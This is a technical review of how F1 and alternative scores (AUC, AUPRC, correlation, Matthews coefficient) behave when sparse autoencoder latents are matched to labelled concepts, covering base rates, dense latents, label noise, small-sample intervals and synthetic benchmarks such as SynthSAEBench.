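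The weight also multiplies the uncertainty in the count of false positives. If the latent above had no false positives among its 1,000 negatives, its converted F1 would be 0.95 at any base rate. But a latent with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.003 has about a 5% chance of producing none in 1,000 negatives, and its F1 would be 0.37 at a base rate of 0.001. Finding no false positives in a balanced set of this size therefore doesn't rule out an F1 that low.

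Unlabelled text can fill much of this gap. The first two terms in the denominator of the F1 formula, pr + (1 − p)f, add up to the latent's firing rate q. So

F1 = 2pr / (p + q)

A researcher can measure the firing rate, q, on millions of unlabelled tokens, and can measure recall using only examples that contain the concept. Calculating F1 this way requires no labelled negatives, but it does require an estimate of the concept's base rate in the unlabelled text. In the worked example, q is 0.016 at a cutoff of 0.1, so F1 is 0.018 / 0.026, or 0.69.

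These conversions assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but both often change with the dataset. If the negatives in a balanced set are near misses, such as sentences about other bridges for the concept "Golden Gate Bridge", the false-positive rate will be higher than on natural text. If the negatives all come from one unrelated source, the rate may be much lower.

### When the concept is common

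A latent that is on for every input has a recall and a false-positive rate of 1. Its score is

F1 = 2p / (p + (1 − p) + p) = 2p / (1 + p)

A latent that is active on every input has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of inputs that carry the concept. This F1 reaches 0.5 at p = 1/3, so with a required F1 of 0.5, the latent counts as a match for any concept carried by at least a third of the inputs. The base rate has to be at least 0.54 for a required F1 of 0.7, and 0.67 for a required F1 of 0.8.

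At a base rate of 0.9, the always-on latent scores 0.947. The latent from the first table, which fires on 90% of the positives and 1% of the negatives, also scores 0.947, though its score is slightly lower before rounding. F1 therefore can't distinguish a good detector of a very common concept from a latent that is always on.

The always-on score also affects averages over concepts. Lipton and colleagues take two labels with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1, for which always-on classifiers score 0.67 and 0.18, an average of 0.42. A perfect classifier for the rare label would raise the average to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for a perfect classifier for the common label. A dictionary's mean best F1 therefore rises more with progress on rare concepts than with equal progress on common ones.

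Averaging F1 scores can also hide useless classifiers. The same paper describes a model that tags biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, using the cutoffs that maximise the average of the per-term F1 scores. The model had no useful signal for some rare terms, and the procedure assigned several of these, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents.

### The firing-rate ceiling

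Most latents have the opposite problem with dense concepts: they are not on often enough. As a share of all inputs, true positives can't exceed the firing rate q or the base rate p. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of inputs with the latent on plus the number with the concept, or q + p as a share. Therefore

F1 ≤ 2 min(q, p) / (q + p)

If a latent is on for 1% of inputs and a concept is present in half of them, the latent's F1 on that concept can't exceed 0.02 / 0.51, or about 0.04. A latent can reach an F1 of 0.5 only if its firing rate is within a factor of three of the concept's base rate, and 0.8 only if it is within a factor of 1.5.

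A latent that fires too rarely for a common concept is a more serious problem than one that fires too often for a rare concept, because no cutoff can raise a latent's firing rate above its rate at a cutoff of zero. When a latent fires too often, a higher cutoff lowers its firing rate and may improve the match.

Training for sparsity makes most latents fire less often than dense concepts occur, which limits their recall and therefore their F1. If an average input activates 32 of 16,384 latents, the mean firing rate is 0.2%. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three SAE designs with 32 active latents per token. The median latent fired on 0.24% to 1.10% of tokens, depending on the design. The median TopK latent, at 0.43%, can't reach an F1 of 0.5 on any concept present in more than 1.3% of tokens.

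Individual latents can still be dense. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that the usual penalty on the number of active latents controls only their mean firing rate, not the spread around it. One latent that is on for half of all tokens adds the same penalty as fifty latents that are each on for a different 1%. But the fifty can reconstruct more, because each has its own direction and can add detail specific to its tokens. With enough latents available, the fifty therefore give a lower training loss. On a concept present in that half of the tokens, each of the fifty would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.04.

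*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews evidence for such fragmentation, and for a related failure in which a general latent survives but stays off in cases where a more specific latent can activate instead. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One activates on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their decoder directions are nevertheless similar (a cosine of 0.74), and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same target word more likely. A researcher testing for "determiner" would measure low recall for each latent, even though both have much the same effect on the model.

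A comparison of token frequencies seems to show the same bias, but partly because the frequency groups differ in size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined latents that respond to one token in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Two thirds of these latents responded to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and only 5.7% responded to the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up just 2% of the vocabulary. Relative to group size, the most common tokens had only slightly fewer latents than the middle group, while most rare tokens had none.

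### Latents that are on most of the time

Although training encourages sparsity, SAEs regularly contain some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Only these latents could match a dense concept on their own, so it matters what they represent.

In 2024 the evidence on dense latents was mostly anecdotal. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the two densest latents were always the same in its SAEs for GPT-2 small. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger towards the end of the text, and the other is active on about 35% and is stronger near the beginning. The paper also reports pairs of dense latents with opposite directions, in which the less dense one looked uninterpretable, and suggests that these may be failures of optimisation.

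Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training alone creates dense latents. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. Almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents still appeared. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. This is good evidence that something in the model's activations is dense, although it doesn't show that each dense latent represents one thing.

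Most of the dense latents form opposite pairs, with each pair covering the positive and negative halves of one direction. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that the subspace these latents span is stable across random seeds, but the individual latents are not. A good F1 score for one of them may therefore not recur in another SAE trained on the same model.

Sun and colleagues sort the dense latents by function, which shows why yes/no labels often miss them. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is a matter of degree. Others depend on the subject of the current passage. One latent was associated with facts about casinos in one text and with healthcare in another, so no fixed label would fit it. In the last layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress words with a particular first letter as the *next* token, and labels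 on the current token would not reveal that. Others affect how confident the model's predictions are and have no obvious counterpart in the text.

One group of dense latents in the early layers responds to "meaningful words" (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), which is the closest match to an ordinary dense concept. Whether a token belongs to this class predicts whether the latent is on with an AUC of about 0.8. For a yes/no predictor, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of "on" tokens and the share of "off" tokens that it classifies correctly. If both shares are 0.8, the F1 is 0.80 for a latent that is on for half of tokens but only 0.44 for one that is on for 10%. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents, and that some may be noisy sums of sparse features.

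*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several latents that are on for more than 90% of tokens, including one with the automatic label "symbols and formatting elements commonly used in programming or markup languages". With a cutoff of zero, the firing-rate ceiling keeps that latent's F1 below 0.5 unless such symbols make up at least 30% of the tokens. A higher cutoff might help, but setting it as a fraction of the maximum activation would be risky, because the paper reports that these latents can be orders of magnitude stronger at the start of a sequence than on normal text. Zhang and Wang also point out that a random sample may contain no input on which such a latent is off, in which case a test of its explanation can't detect false positives.

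Larger comparisons suggest that very active latents are somewhat harder to interpret than the rest. Zhang and Wang ranked the latents of more than 600 SAEs by their average share of the total activation. They then gave a language model an explanation of a latent and had it put three inputs in order of activation. The model succeeded in 61.8% of trials for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 17% expected from guessing. This small gap remained when they compared latents with similar firing rates, so firing rate alone does not explain it. They found no significant gap for two of the seven SAE designs.

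Dense latents can also change which dictionary scores higher. Quirke and colleagues force every activation to be 0 or 1, so each latent is already a yes/no classifier and needs no cutoff. Averaged over latents, explanations of these binary latents scored as well as or better than explanations of ordinary ones. But some binary latents were active on more than half of all tokens and made no sense, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. Weighting each latent by its firing rate gave the ordinary latents a slightly higher average score.

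Smith and colleagues removed most latents with firing rates above 10% by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the firing rate, which made reconstruction modestly worse. They were unsure whether this is an improvement, since the penalty may split one dense latent into several sparser ones that are just as hard to interpret. If so, it would also make dense concepts harder to match.

### Errors in the labels

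Suppose a latent is on exactly when the concept is present, but the dataset lacks a share m of the true labels. The latent's activations on the unlabelled cases count as false positives. Precision falls to 1 − m, recall stays at 1, and

F1 = 2(1 − m) / (2 − m)

The perfect latent scores 0.89 when 20% of the labels are missing, 0.67 when half are missing, and 0.5 when two thirds are missing. The base rate has no effect here, because only inputs that carry the concept can have missing labels. Incomplete records, such as protein databases in which many sites have never been studied, produce these errors.

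Errors in both directions do far more damage to rare concepts. If a share e of all labels flips at random, the perfect latent scores

F1 = 2p(1 − e) / (p + p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e)

If each label has a probability e = 0.01 of being wrong, a latent that detects the concept perfectly has an F1 score of 0.99 at a base rate of 0.5, 0.66 at 0.01 and 0.17 at 0.001. At a base rate of 0.001, 100,000 tokens contain 100 true cases. On average, one of these loses its label and 999 other tokens are wrongly given one. The perfect latent finds only 99 of the 1,098 labelled tokens, so its measured recall is 0.09. At a base rate of 0.0001, the perfect latent has an F1 score of 0.0194, which is lower than the 0.0200 for a latent that is always on, so labels with a 1% error rate are useless for a concept that rare.

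A missing label makes a correct activation of the latent count as a false positive, and a wrongly added label makes a correct non-activation count as a miss. Oikarinen and colleagues use both kinds of label error to test the metrics themselves.

Random label errors lower every latent's score, but by different amounts. Random omissions act like a lower base rate and favour precise latents over those with high recall, but a perfect latent keeps the highest expected score. When the errors are systematic, an imperfect latent can score higher. Suppose 100 texts express anger, 40 of them in explicit words, and the annotators labelled only those 40. One latent is on for all 100 texts and another only for the 40 explicit ones. The first scores 0.57 and the second scores 1, so the researcher picks the second and labels it "anger", although it detects only angry words. If the annotators had missed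 60 texts at random instead, the first latent would still have scored 0.57, but the second would have scored about 0.40.

More data averages out random label errors but not systematic ones, which also appear in a held-out set from the same source. A dataset can also be faulty because of how it was assembled, even if every label is correct. Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and one of the best turned out to respond to question marks. Their harmless prompts included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They found the problem by looking at what the latent responded to, not from its score.

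CoLA is a noisy dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Smith and colleagues cite a finding that one latent predicts grammaticality in CoLA about as accurately as the official labels do. Scoring that latent against those labels would understate its accuracy.

### Ten or twenty positives

Even with perfect labels, a handful of positives says little about F1. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, treat the number of true positives as a binomial count out of TP + FP + FN, with the Jaccard index as the probability of success. One of their methods puts a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that behaves well in small samples, around the Jaccard index and converts its ends to F1. For a latent with precision and recall of 0.7, the 95% intervals are:

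| Positives | TP | FP | FN | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.72 |

With 10 positives, the data are compatible with both a latent that fails a required F1 of 0.5 and one that passes with an F1 of 0.8. The number of negatives hardly matters, so a dataset of a million tokens with 10 positives belongs in the first row. Jørgensen and Hansen ignore tags with fewer than 50 positives. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding 50 takes about half a million labelled tokens.

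The Wald interval, a common alternative to the Wilson interval, extends a multiple of the estimated standard error on either side of the estimate. It fails when a latent has no false positives or false negatives, because the estimated standard error is then zero. With 10 true positives and no errors, the Wald interval runs from 1 to 1, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. Intervals from resampling the data also become erratic in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding a small number of artificial observations to each of the four cells of the confusion table before resampling.

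These intervals are still too narrow for most matching studies. The binomial model assumes independent inputs, but 20 positive tokens may come from two documents. It also assumes that the researcher fixed the latent and the cutoff beforehand.

### What can be done about it

The easiest remedy is to report the base rate, precision and recall with every F1 score. Readers can then calculate the false-positive rate and convert the score to another base rate. These figures don't correct for label errors, and the conversion fails if the new inputs differ in kind as well as in the proportion that contain the concept.

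Subtracting the always-on score, 2p / (1 + p), from F1 shows when a latent's high score on a common concept is mostly due to the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5, an F1 of 0.70 becomes 0.03. For rare concepts, the always-on score is close to zero, so subtracting it changes F1 very little. The differences aren't comparable between concepts with different base rates, because a perfect latent gets 0.33 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.01. Dividing by the largest possible difference, (1 − p) / (1 + p), gives every perfect latent a score of 1, but an imperfect latent's score still depends on the base rate. The latent from the first table gets 0.83 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.62 at 0.01.

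To check for missing labels, a researcher can relabel a sample of the false positives. The latent in the worked example has 70 false positives at a cutoff of 0.1. If 12 out of 30 sampled turn out to carry the concept, then about 28 of the 70 probably do. Counting those 28 as true positives raises F1 from 0.69 to 0.82. But the annotators may also have missed the concept in cases where the latent was off, which this sample doesn't include. If only 0.5% of the 9,830 supposed true negatives carry the concept, they add 49 false negatives and F1 falls back to 0.70.

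A fair correction therefore also needs a sample of inputs with the latent off, and for a rare concept that sample must be large to include any examples of it. The correction should also cover inputs on which the competing latents are on. Otherwise, the latent whose inputs are rechecked will gain an advantage over the others. Annotators should see these inputs mixed together, without knowing which latent was on, because someone who expects to find the concept is more likely to find it.

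## Tests of F1 against other scores

F1 is one of many scores for comparing a latent with a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, most of them from 19 earlier studies that had typically used one or two each without justifying the choice. Each score depends only on the activations of a unit (a neuron, probe or SAE latent) on a set of inputs and the concept's labels for those inputs. Since the activations and labels stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the score.

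### Scores that need no cutoff

Several of the alternative scores use raw activations instead of applying a cutoff. The worked example, with 100 tokens that carry the concept and 9,900 that don't, shows how these scores behave.

AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. If tokens in the same activation band count as tied, the latent in the example has an AUC of 0.986. A researcher matching by AUC would keep the latent with the highest AUC for each concept, without setting a cutoff. For rare concepts, however, a latent with a high AUC can still produce many false positives. At a cutoff of zero, the example latent has an F1 of only 0.28, but the resulting yes/no classifier has an AUC of 0.96.

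AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes from lowering the cutoff step by step. It averages the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there:

AUPRC = Σ (R_i − R_(i−1)) × P_i

In the example, the AUPRC is 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.56 + 0.08 × 0.16 + 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.70, while a random ranking would score about 0.01. Matching by AUPRC favours latents that stay precise over a range of cutoffs, whereas a latent needs only one good cutoff to get a high best F1.

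The (Pearson) correlation between a latent's activations and yes/no labels is

r = √(p(1 − p)) × (m₁ − m₀) / s

where p is the base rate, m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and s is the standard deviation of all activations. If the three active bands of the example have activations of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.05, the correlation is 0.78. Matching by correlation also needs no cutoff, but outliers can distort it. One extra token without the concept and with an activation of 5 lowers the correlation to 0.63, and an activation of 50 lowers it to 0.11. AUPRC stays at 0.69 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the activations.

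The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between a latent and a label after a cutoff has made the latent's activations binary. Studies of SAE latents don't appear to use it for matching, but it would separate good detectors from always-on latents when a concept is common, which F1 can fail to do. At a base rate of 0.9, both had an F1 of 0.947, but the good detector has a Matthews coefficient of 0.68 and the always-on latent has one of zero, by convention. For rare concepts, the coefficient is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, so switching to it from F1 would change little. The latent in the example has a coefficient of 0.71 at both the 0.5 and 0.1 cutoffs.

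### Halving and doubling the labels

A useful score should be highest for the correct concept and lower for one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imitate these two mistakes by changing the labels at random. In the missing labels test, they delete each positive label with probability one half. In the extra labels test, they add enough positive labels to random inputs to double the expected number. A score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

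The tests covered real units in eight settings, including output neurons of image classifiers and of the language model GPT-2, hidden neurons of two image networks, and probes for bird attributes. None of these units were SAE latents. The tests also covered simulated ideal units, which are on exactly when the concept is present, with firing rates from about 50% down to 0.01%.

The paper uses the simulation framing, with the unit as truth, so its "recall" is precision here and its "precision" is recall. AUC and AUPRC also change with the framing. The versions defined above, with the labels as truth, appear in the paper as "Inverse AUC" and "Inverse AUPRC". The table gives the share of units for which each score fell:

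| Score as named here | Name in the paper | Labels halved, real units | Labels halved, ideal units | Labels doubled, real units | Labels doubled, ideal units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Jaccard index | IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | pass |
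| AUPRC, unit as truth | AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | pass |
| AUPRC, labels as truth | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 100% | 96% | 90% | borderline |
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | fail |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | fail |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% | fail |
| AUC, unit as truth | AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% | fail |
| AUC, labels as truth | Inverse AUC | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% | fail |

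Adding labels can only raise precision, because some of the new labels turn false positives into true positives. Deleting labels at random doesn't change expected recall, so for real units recall falls about half the time by chance.

Researchers would normally compute a latent's AUPRC with the labels as truth, but a different version of AUPRC is the one that passes. The usual version fails only for an ideal unit that is on for half of all inputs. Doubling the positive labels then makes almost every input positive, so any ranking has a precision near 1. This failure hardly matters for sparse concepts.

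Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a sampling method that uses fewer inputs, half taken from the unit's strongest activations and half chosen at random. With 25 inputs of each kind, doubling the labels lowered correlation in only 60% of cases. The unit is strongly active on most inputs in such a sample, so the score behaves much like precision. Correcting for the unequal sampling would remove the bias.

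### Why some scores fail for rare concepts

For an ideal unit, the size of the fall depends only on the score and the firing rate. Correlation is rescaled here to run from 0 to 1:

| Score | Labels | Fall at a firing rate of 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | halved or doubled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard index | halved or doubled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | halved | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
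| Accuracy | halved | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| AUC, labels as truth | halved | 0.026 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| AUC, unit as truth | doubled | 0.084 | 0.0077 | 0.0008 |

Suppose a latent is on for exactly the 1,000 tokens in a million that carry the concept. Deleting a random half of the labels creates 500 false positives and lowers F1 to 0.67. Accuracy and AUC both stay above 0.999, because accuracy depends on the errors as a share of all million tokens and AUC depends on them as a share of the 999,500 negatives. If a researcher ranked candidate concepts by either score, the right concept and a random half of it would be almost tied.

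The real units show the same pattern. Accuracy fell for at least 87% of units in each test on the bird attributes, all of which occur in at least 5% of images. It fell for none of the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier when half the labels were missing, with each class making up 0.1% of the images.

These results apply to sparse latents to the extent that a latent resembles an ideal unit. If it matches the concept only partly, F1 can be insensitive too. In the missing labels test, F1 fell for only 57% of the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, compared with an average of 94% over all settings. The cutoff may have been so high that these neurons were on for far fewer images than contained the concept. If TP now denotes true positives as a share of all inputs and q is the firing rate, halving the labels changes F1 from 2TP / (q + p) to 2TP / (2q + p). These values are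 nearly equal when q is much smaller than p.

The same thing would happen to a dense concept split across latents. A latent that is on for 1% of tokens, all of them within a concept that covers half the text, has an F1 of 0.0392. Removing half the labels lowers its F1 to 0.0385, a fall too small to pass the test, while the correlation between its on/off values and the labels falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

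Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, because real concepts are not random subsets of one another. The scores that had passed still passed. In some cases, the failing scores changed more often than they had in the random tests. For example, accuracy fell for 71% of units when the concept was too broad, compared with 46% for random additions.

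Insensitivity to missing labels can be a fault or an advantage, depending on the data. If a database is incomplete, a researcher may want a score that hardly reacts to missing labels, because they are errors. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point about evaluations with artificially generated images, where inputs from other prompts count as negatives even if they contain the concept. Recall and AUC with labels as truth are less affected by this than F1, but neither can show that a proposed concept is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary for a reliable score, but not sufficient.

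### Units whose function is known

The second experiment tests whether a score picks out the right concept among many. It uses output neurons because their correct concepts are known. Each one stands for a class in an image classifier or a next token in GPT-2. For each setting, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pair of a neuron and a concept, then ranked all the pairs together. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 classes, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They evaluated each ranking by its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one.

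| Score | Mean result over ten settings | Mean rank among 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 2.3 |
| AUPRC, unit as truth | 0.841 | 3.9 |
| F1 and Jaccard index | 0.814 | 6.7 |
| Recall | 0.804 | 7.9 |
| AUC, unit as truth | 0.765 | 11.0 |
| AUC, labels as truth | 0.757 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 10.8 |
| AUPRC, labels as truth | 0.690 | 9.3 |
| Precision | 0.672 | 11.3 |

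F1 is only slightly ahead of recall, which failed the missing labels test. The ranking of scores also depends on which wrong concepts are available. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, precision reached 0.999. Adding 400 broader categories and units for them lowered precision to 0.083, because a unit for one dog breed is just as precise for "dog". F1 dropped to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940.

Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in the bird classifier lowered the result for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other scores unchanged. Most SAE latents are zero on nearly every input, so cosine similarity and correlation should be close for them, but the two could differ for dense latents.

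AUPRC with the unit as truth beat F1 partly because some of the labels were graded. In three settings, another model supplied the concept labels as continuous scores, and this version of AUPRC came first in all of them. Its lead over F1 averaged 0.055 in those settings and 0.014 in the other seven, so a dataset with yes/no labels would provide only the smaller advantage. AUPRC with the labels as truth did worse than F1, probably because a common concept gets a high AUPRC from almost any ranking, which matters when a single list mixes common and rare concepts. This problem does not arise when choosing the best latent for one concept, since the base rate is the same for every candidate.

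Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this experiment, because output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

### Whether to discard activation strength

Unlike F1, correlation and cosine similarity use the strength of each activation. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that F1 scored lower because reducing each activation to on or off loses information, and because no single cutoff suits every unit.

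Their results across settings suggest that the second reason explains much of the gap. They counted a unit as on for a fixed top percentage of inputs, and used the same percentage for all units in a setting. This works well if all concepts are equally common. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes with their original labels, F1 scored 0.9989 and correlation 0.9998. The two bird settings, where attributes vary in frequency, account for about 70% of F1's total deficit, and the mean difference in the other eight settings is only 0.023. When frequencies vary, the fixed percentage limits F1. For example, a unit that is on for 10% of images can't score above 0.4 for an attribute present in 40%. A separate cutoff for each latent, as in the sweeps by Simon and Zou and by Karvonen and colleagues, would remove this limit, so the experiment doesn't show that correlation is better than F1 with swept cutoffs.

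Klotz and colleagues deliberately discard activation strength to penalise latents that mix concepts. They compared this binary procedure with non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds groups of latents using raw activations. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, matching pursuit was competitive for small and moderate dictionaries. On photographs of birds, it did little better than with an untrained SAE. They suggest this is because the labels are binary and SAE training already makes latents select concepts in a nearly yes/no way.

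This comparison is closer to the matching problem than one based on output neurons, because it uses SAE latents. But it favours the binary method, because that method adds latents until F1 stops improving and is then judged by F1. The additional test with edited images also uses only whether each latent is on or off.

The disagreement is partly about what a match should mean. Suppose a latent is on exactly when a rare concept is present, with an activation of 1 on half of those inputs and 0.1 on the rest. Its F1 at a cutoff of zero is 1, but its correlation with the labels is only about 0.77. Yes/no labels give no reason to penalise that variation. Suppose instead that the weak activations belong to a different concept. F1 at a cutoff of zero counts them as errors, while correlation stays high because it mostly reflects the strong activations. Penalising the weak activations makes sense when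 the aim is to judge whether the SAE has separated the concepts. Someone who wants a monitor can raise the cutoff and use the latent anyway. They could choose latents by correlation or AUPRC, but would still need to set a cutoff and measure precision and recall at it before using one.

Quirke and colleagues show that activation strength carries information that matters for the model's predictions. They trained binary versions of SAEs and of transcoders, which predict a layer component's output from its input. Replacing the model's activations with the binary reconstructions harmed its predictions more than replacing them with ordinary reconstructions did. They suggest that some concepts are best expressed as continuous values and others as discrete ones, and that future dictionaries might mix the two.

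### Weighting F1 by firing frequency

The same study reports a frequency-adjusted F1, in which latents that fire often count for more in the average. Quirke and colleagues give no formula, but the natural one is

Σ q_i × F1_i / Σ q_i

where q_i is the firing rate of latent i. Suppose one latent has an F1 of 0.9 and is on for 0.1% of tokens, while another has 0.3 and is on for half of them. Their plain mean is 0.60, and their weighted mean is 0.30. The adjustment describes how good the average activation is, rather than the average latent. It doesn't change any latent's own F1, so it can't change which latent matches a concept.

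The F1 scores for binary and ordinary latents rate written explanations, not matches with labelled concepts. Weighting the average towards dense latents put ordinary latents ahead of binary ones in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, but binary latents stayed ahead in the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. There, on the task of judging whether a highlighted token activated the latent, binary latents scored 0.88 and ordinary ones 0.78 without the weights, and 0.80 and 0.66 with them. That result comes from a single training run. In a matching study, a weighted average would also let a few dense latents outweigh thousands of sparse ones, so it is best reported next to the plain average.

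## Tests where the labels are exact: synthetic data and games

When a program generates the data or the rules of a game determine every label, annotation errors cannot explain a low F1. Instead, the model may not represent the concept, the SAE may have split it across several latents or merged it with something else, or the cutoff may be poor. Researchers who construct synthetic activations know the concept is present because they put it there. For a game-playing model, they can check by training a probe on the activations. If the probe predicts the concept almost perfectly and no single latent comes close, the SAE is responsible for the low F1.

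Ordinary text rarely allows such a clean test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post about the chess and Othello tests, gives the word "lead" as an example, because a string search for the chemical element also finds the verb. Abstract concepts have no single word to search for. In chess, the moves determine where each piece is.

### A generator with 16,384 known features

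*SynthSAEBench* replaces the language model with a program. The program holds 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For every input it decides which features are present, gives each of them a strength, and adds them up:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength (zero if the feature is absent), and b is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are present. There are 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Reading one feature therefore also picks up a little of the others.

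The developers made the data difficult in ways they expect of real models. Base firing probabilities run from 40% for the most common feature down to 0.05% for the rarest. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as a golden retriever is always a dog and never a poodle.

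The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because the developers assume that SAEs for language models also have too few latents to represent every feature.

*SynthSAEBench* pairs each latent with the feature whose direction has the largest absolute cosine with the latent's decoder direction, then measures precision, recall and F1 with the activation cutoff at zero. Because it doesn't choose pairs by F1, the scores aren't inflated by lucky matches among thousands of candidates. But a latent that detects one feature well gets a poor score if its decoder direction is closer to another feature's direction. The resulting F1 is an average over latents, so it isn't comparable to a coverage score.

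The developers trained five types of SAE with five random seeds each. L0 in the table is the mean number of latents that are on per input. The mean cosine comes from a separate one-to-one matching of latents with features, and explained variance measures reconstruction. The scores are from *SynthSAEBench*'s results page:

| SAE type | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Mean cosine at L0 = 25 | Explained variance at L0 = 25 |
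|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Standard (ReLU with a penalty) | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

The standard deviation of F1 between seeds is below 0.005 in every case, so the larger gaps are not noise.

### What trades precision for recall

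The results page lists F1 without precision and recall, but the paper plots both for L0 values from 15 to 45. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision. With 4,096 latents, increasing L0 from 20 to 25 raises the mean firing rate from 0.49% to 0.61%. Some of the extra activations occur where the paired feature is present and the latent used to miss it, but others come from interference by other features. Raising L0 has an effect similar to lowering the cutoff on every latent, except that it happens during training.

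JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs lose about 0.09 of F1 when L0 rises from 20 to 25, even though about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present per input. The developers attribute this to absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays off whenever a latent for a more specific feature can represent both. Suppose "dog" is present in 1,000 inputs and four breeds account for 200 each. If each breed's latent includes the "dog" direction, the SAE can leave the "dog" latent off for those 800 inputs. The "dog" latent still has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. An SAE that does this needs fewer than 25 active latents per input, so the extra activations at an L0 of 25 are probably false positives. Raising the cutoff after training might remove some of them, but the benchmark fixes the cutoff at zero and doesn't test this.

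In Matryoshka SAEs, a general latent is less likely to stay off when its feature is present. Training requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the input on their own, and requires the same of the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full set. If a general latent among the first 128 is off, a specific latent further down the list can't make up for it in the reconstruction that uses only those 128.

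Good reconstruction is a poor guide here to how well latents match the true features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to best fit what is still unexplained, have the highest explained variance in the table and the lowest F1. When the developers put the features in fewer dimensions, which increases interference, these SAEs explained even more of the variance but their F1 fell. The developers conclude that these SAEs fit the interference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar gap on its own synthetic data, where three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

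Making feature strength more variable lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because a weak occurrence of a feature looks much like interference. More correlation between features lowered F1 slightly. Across all these variations, Matryoshka SAEs generally had the highest F1.

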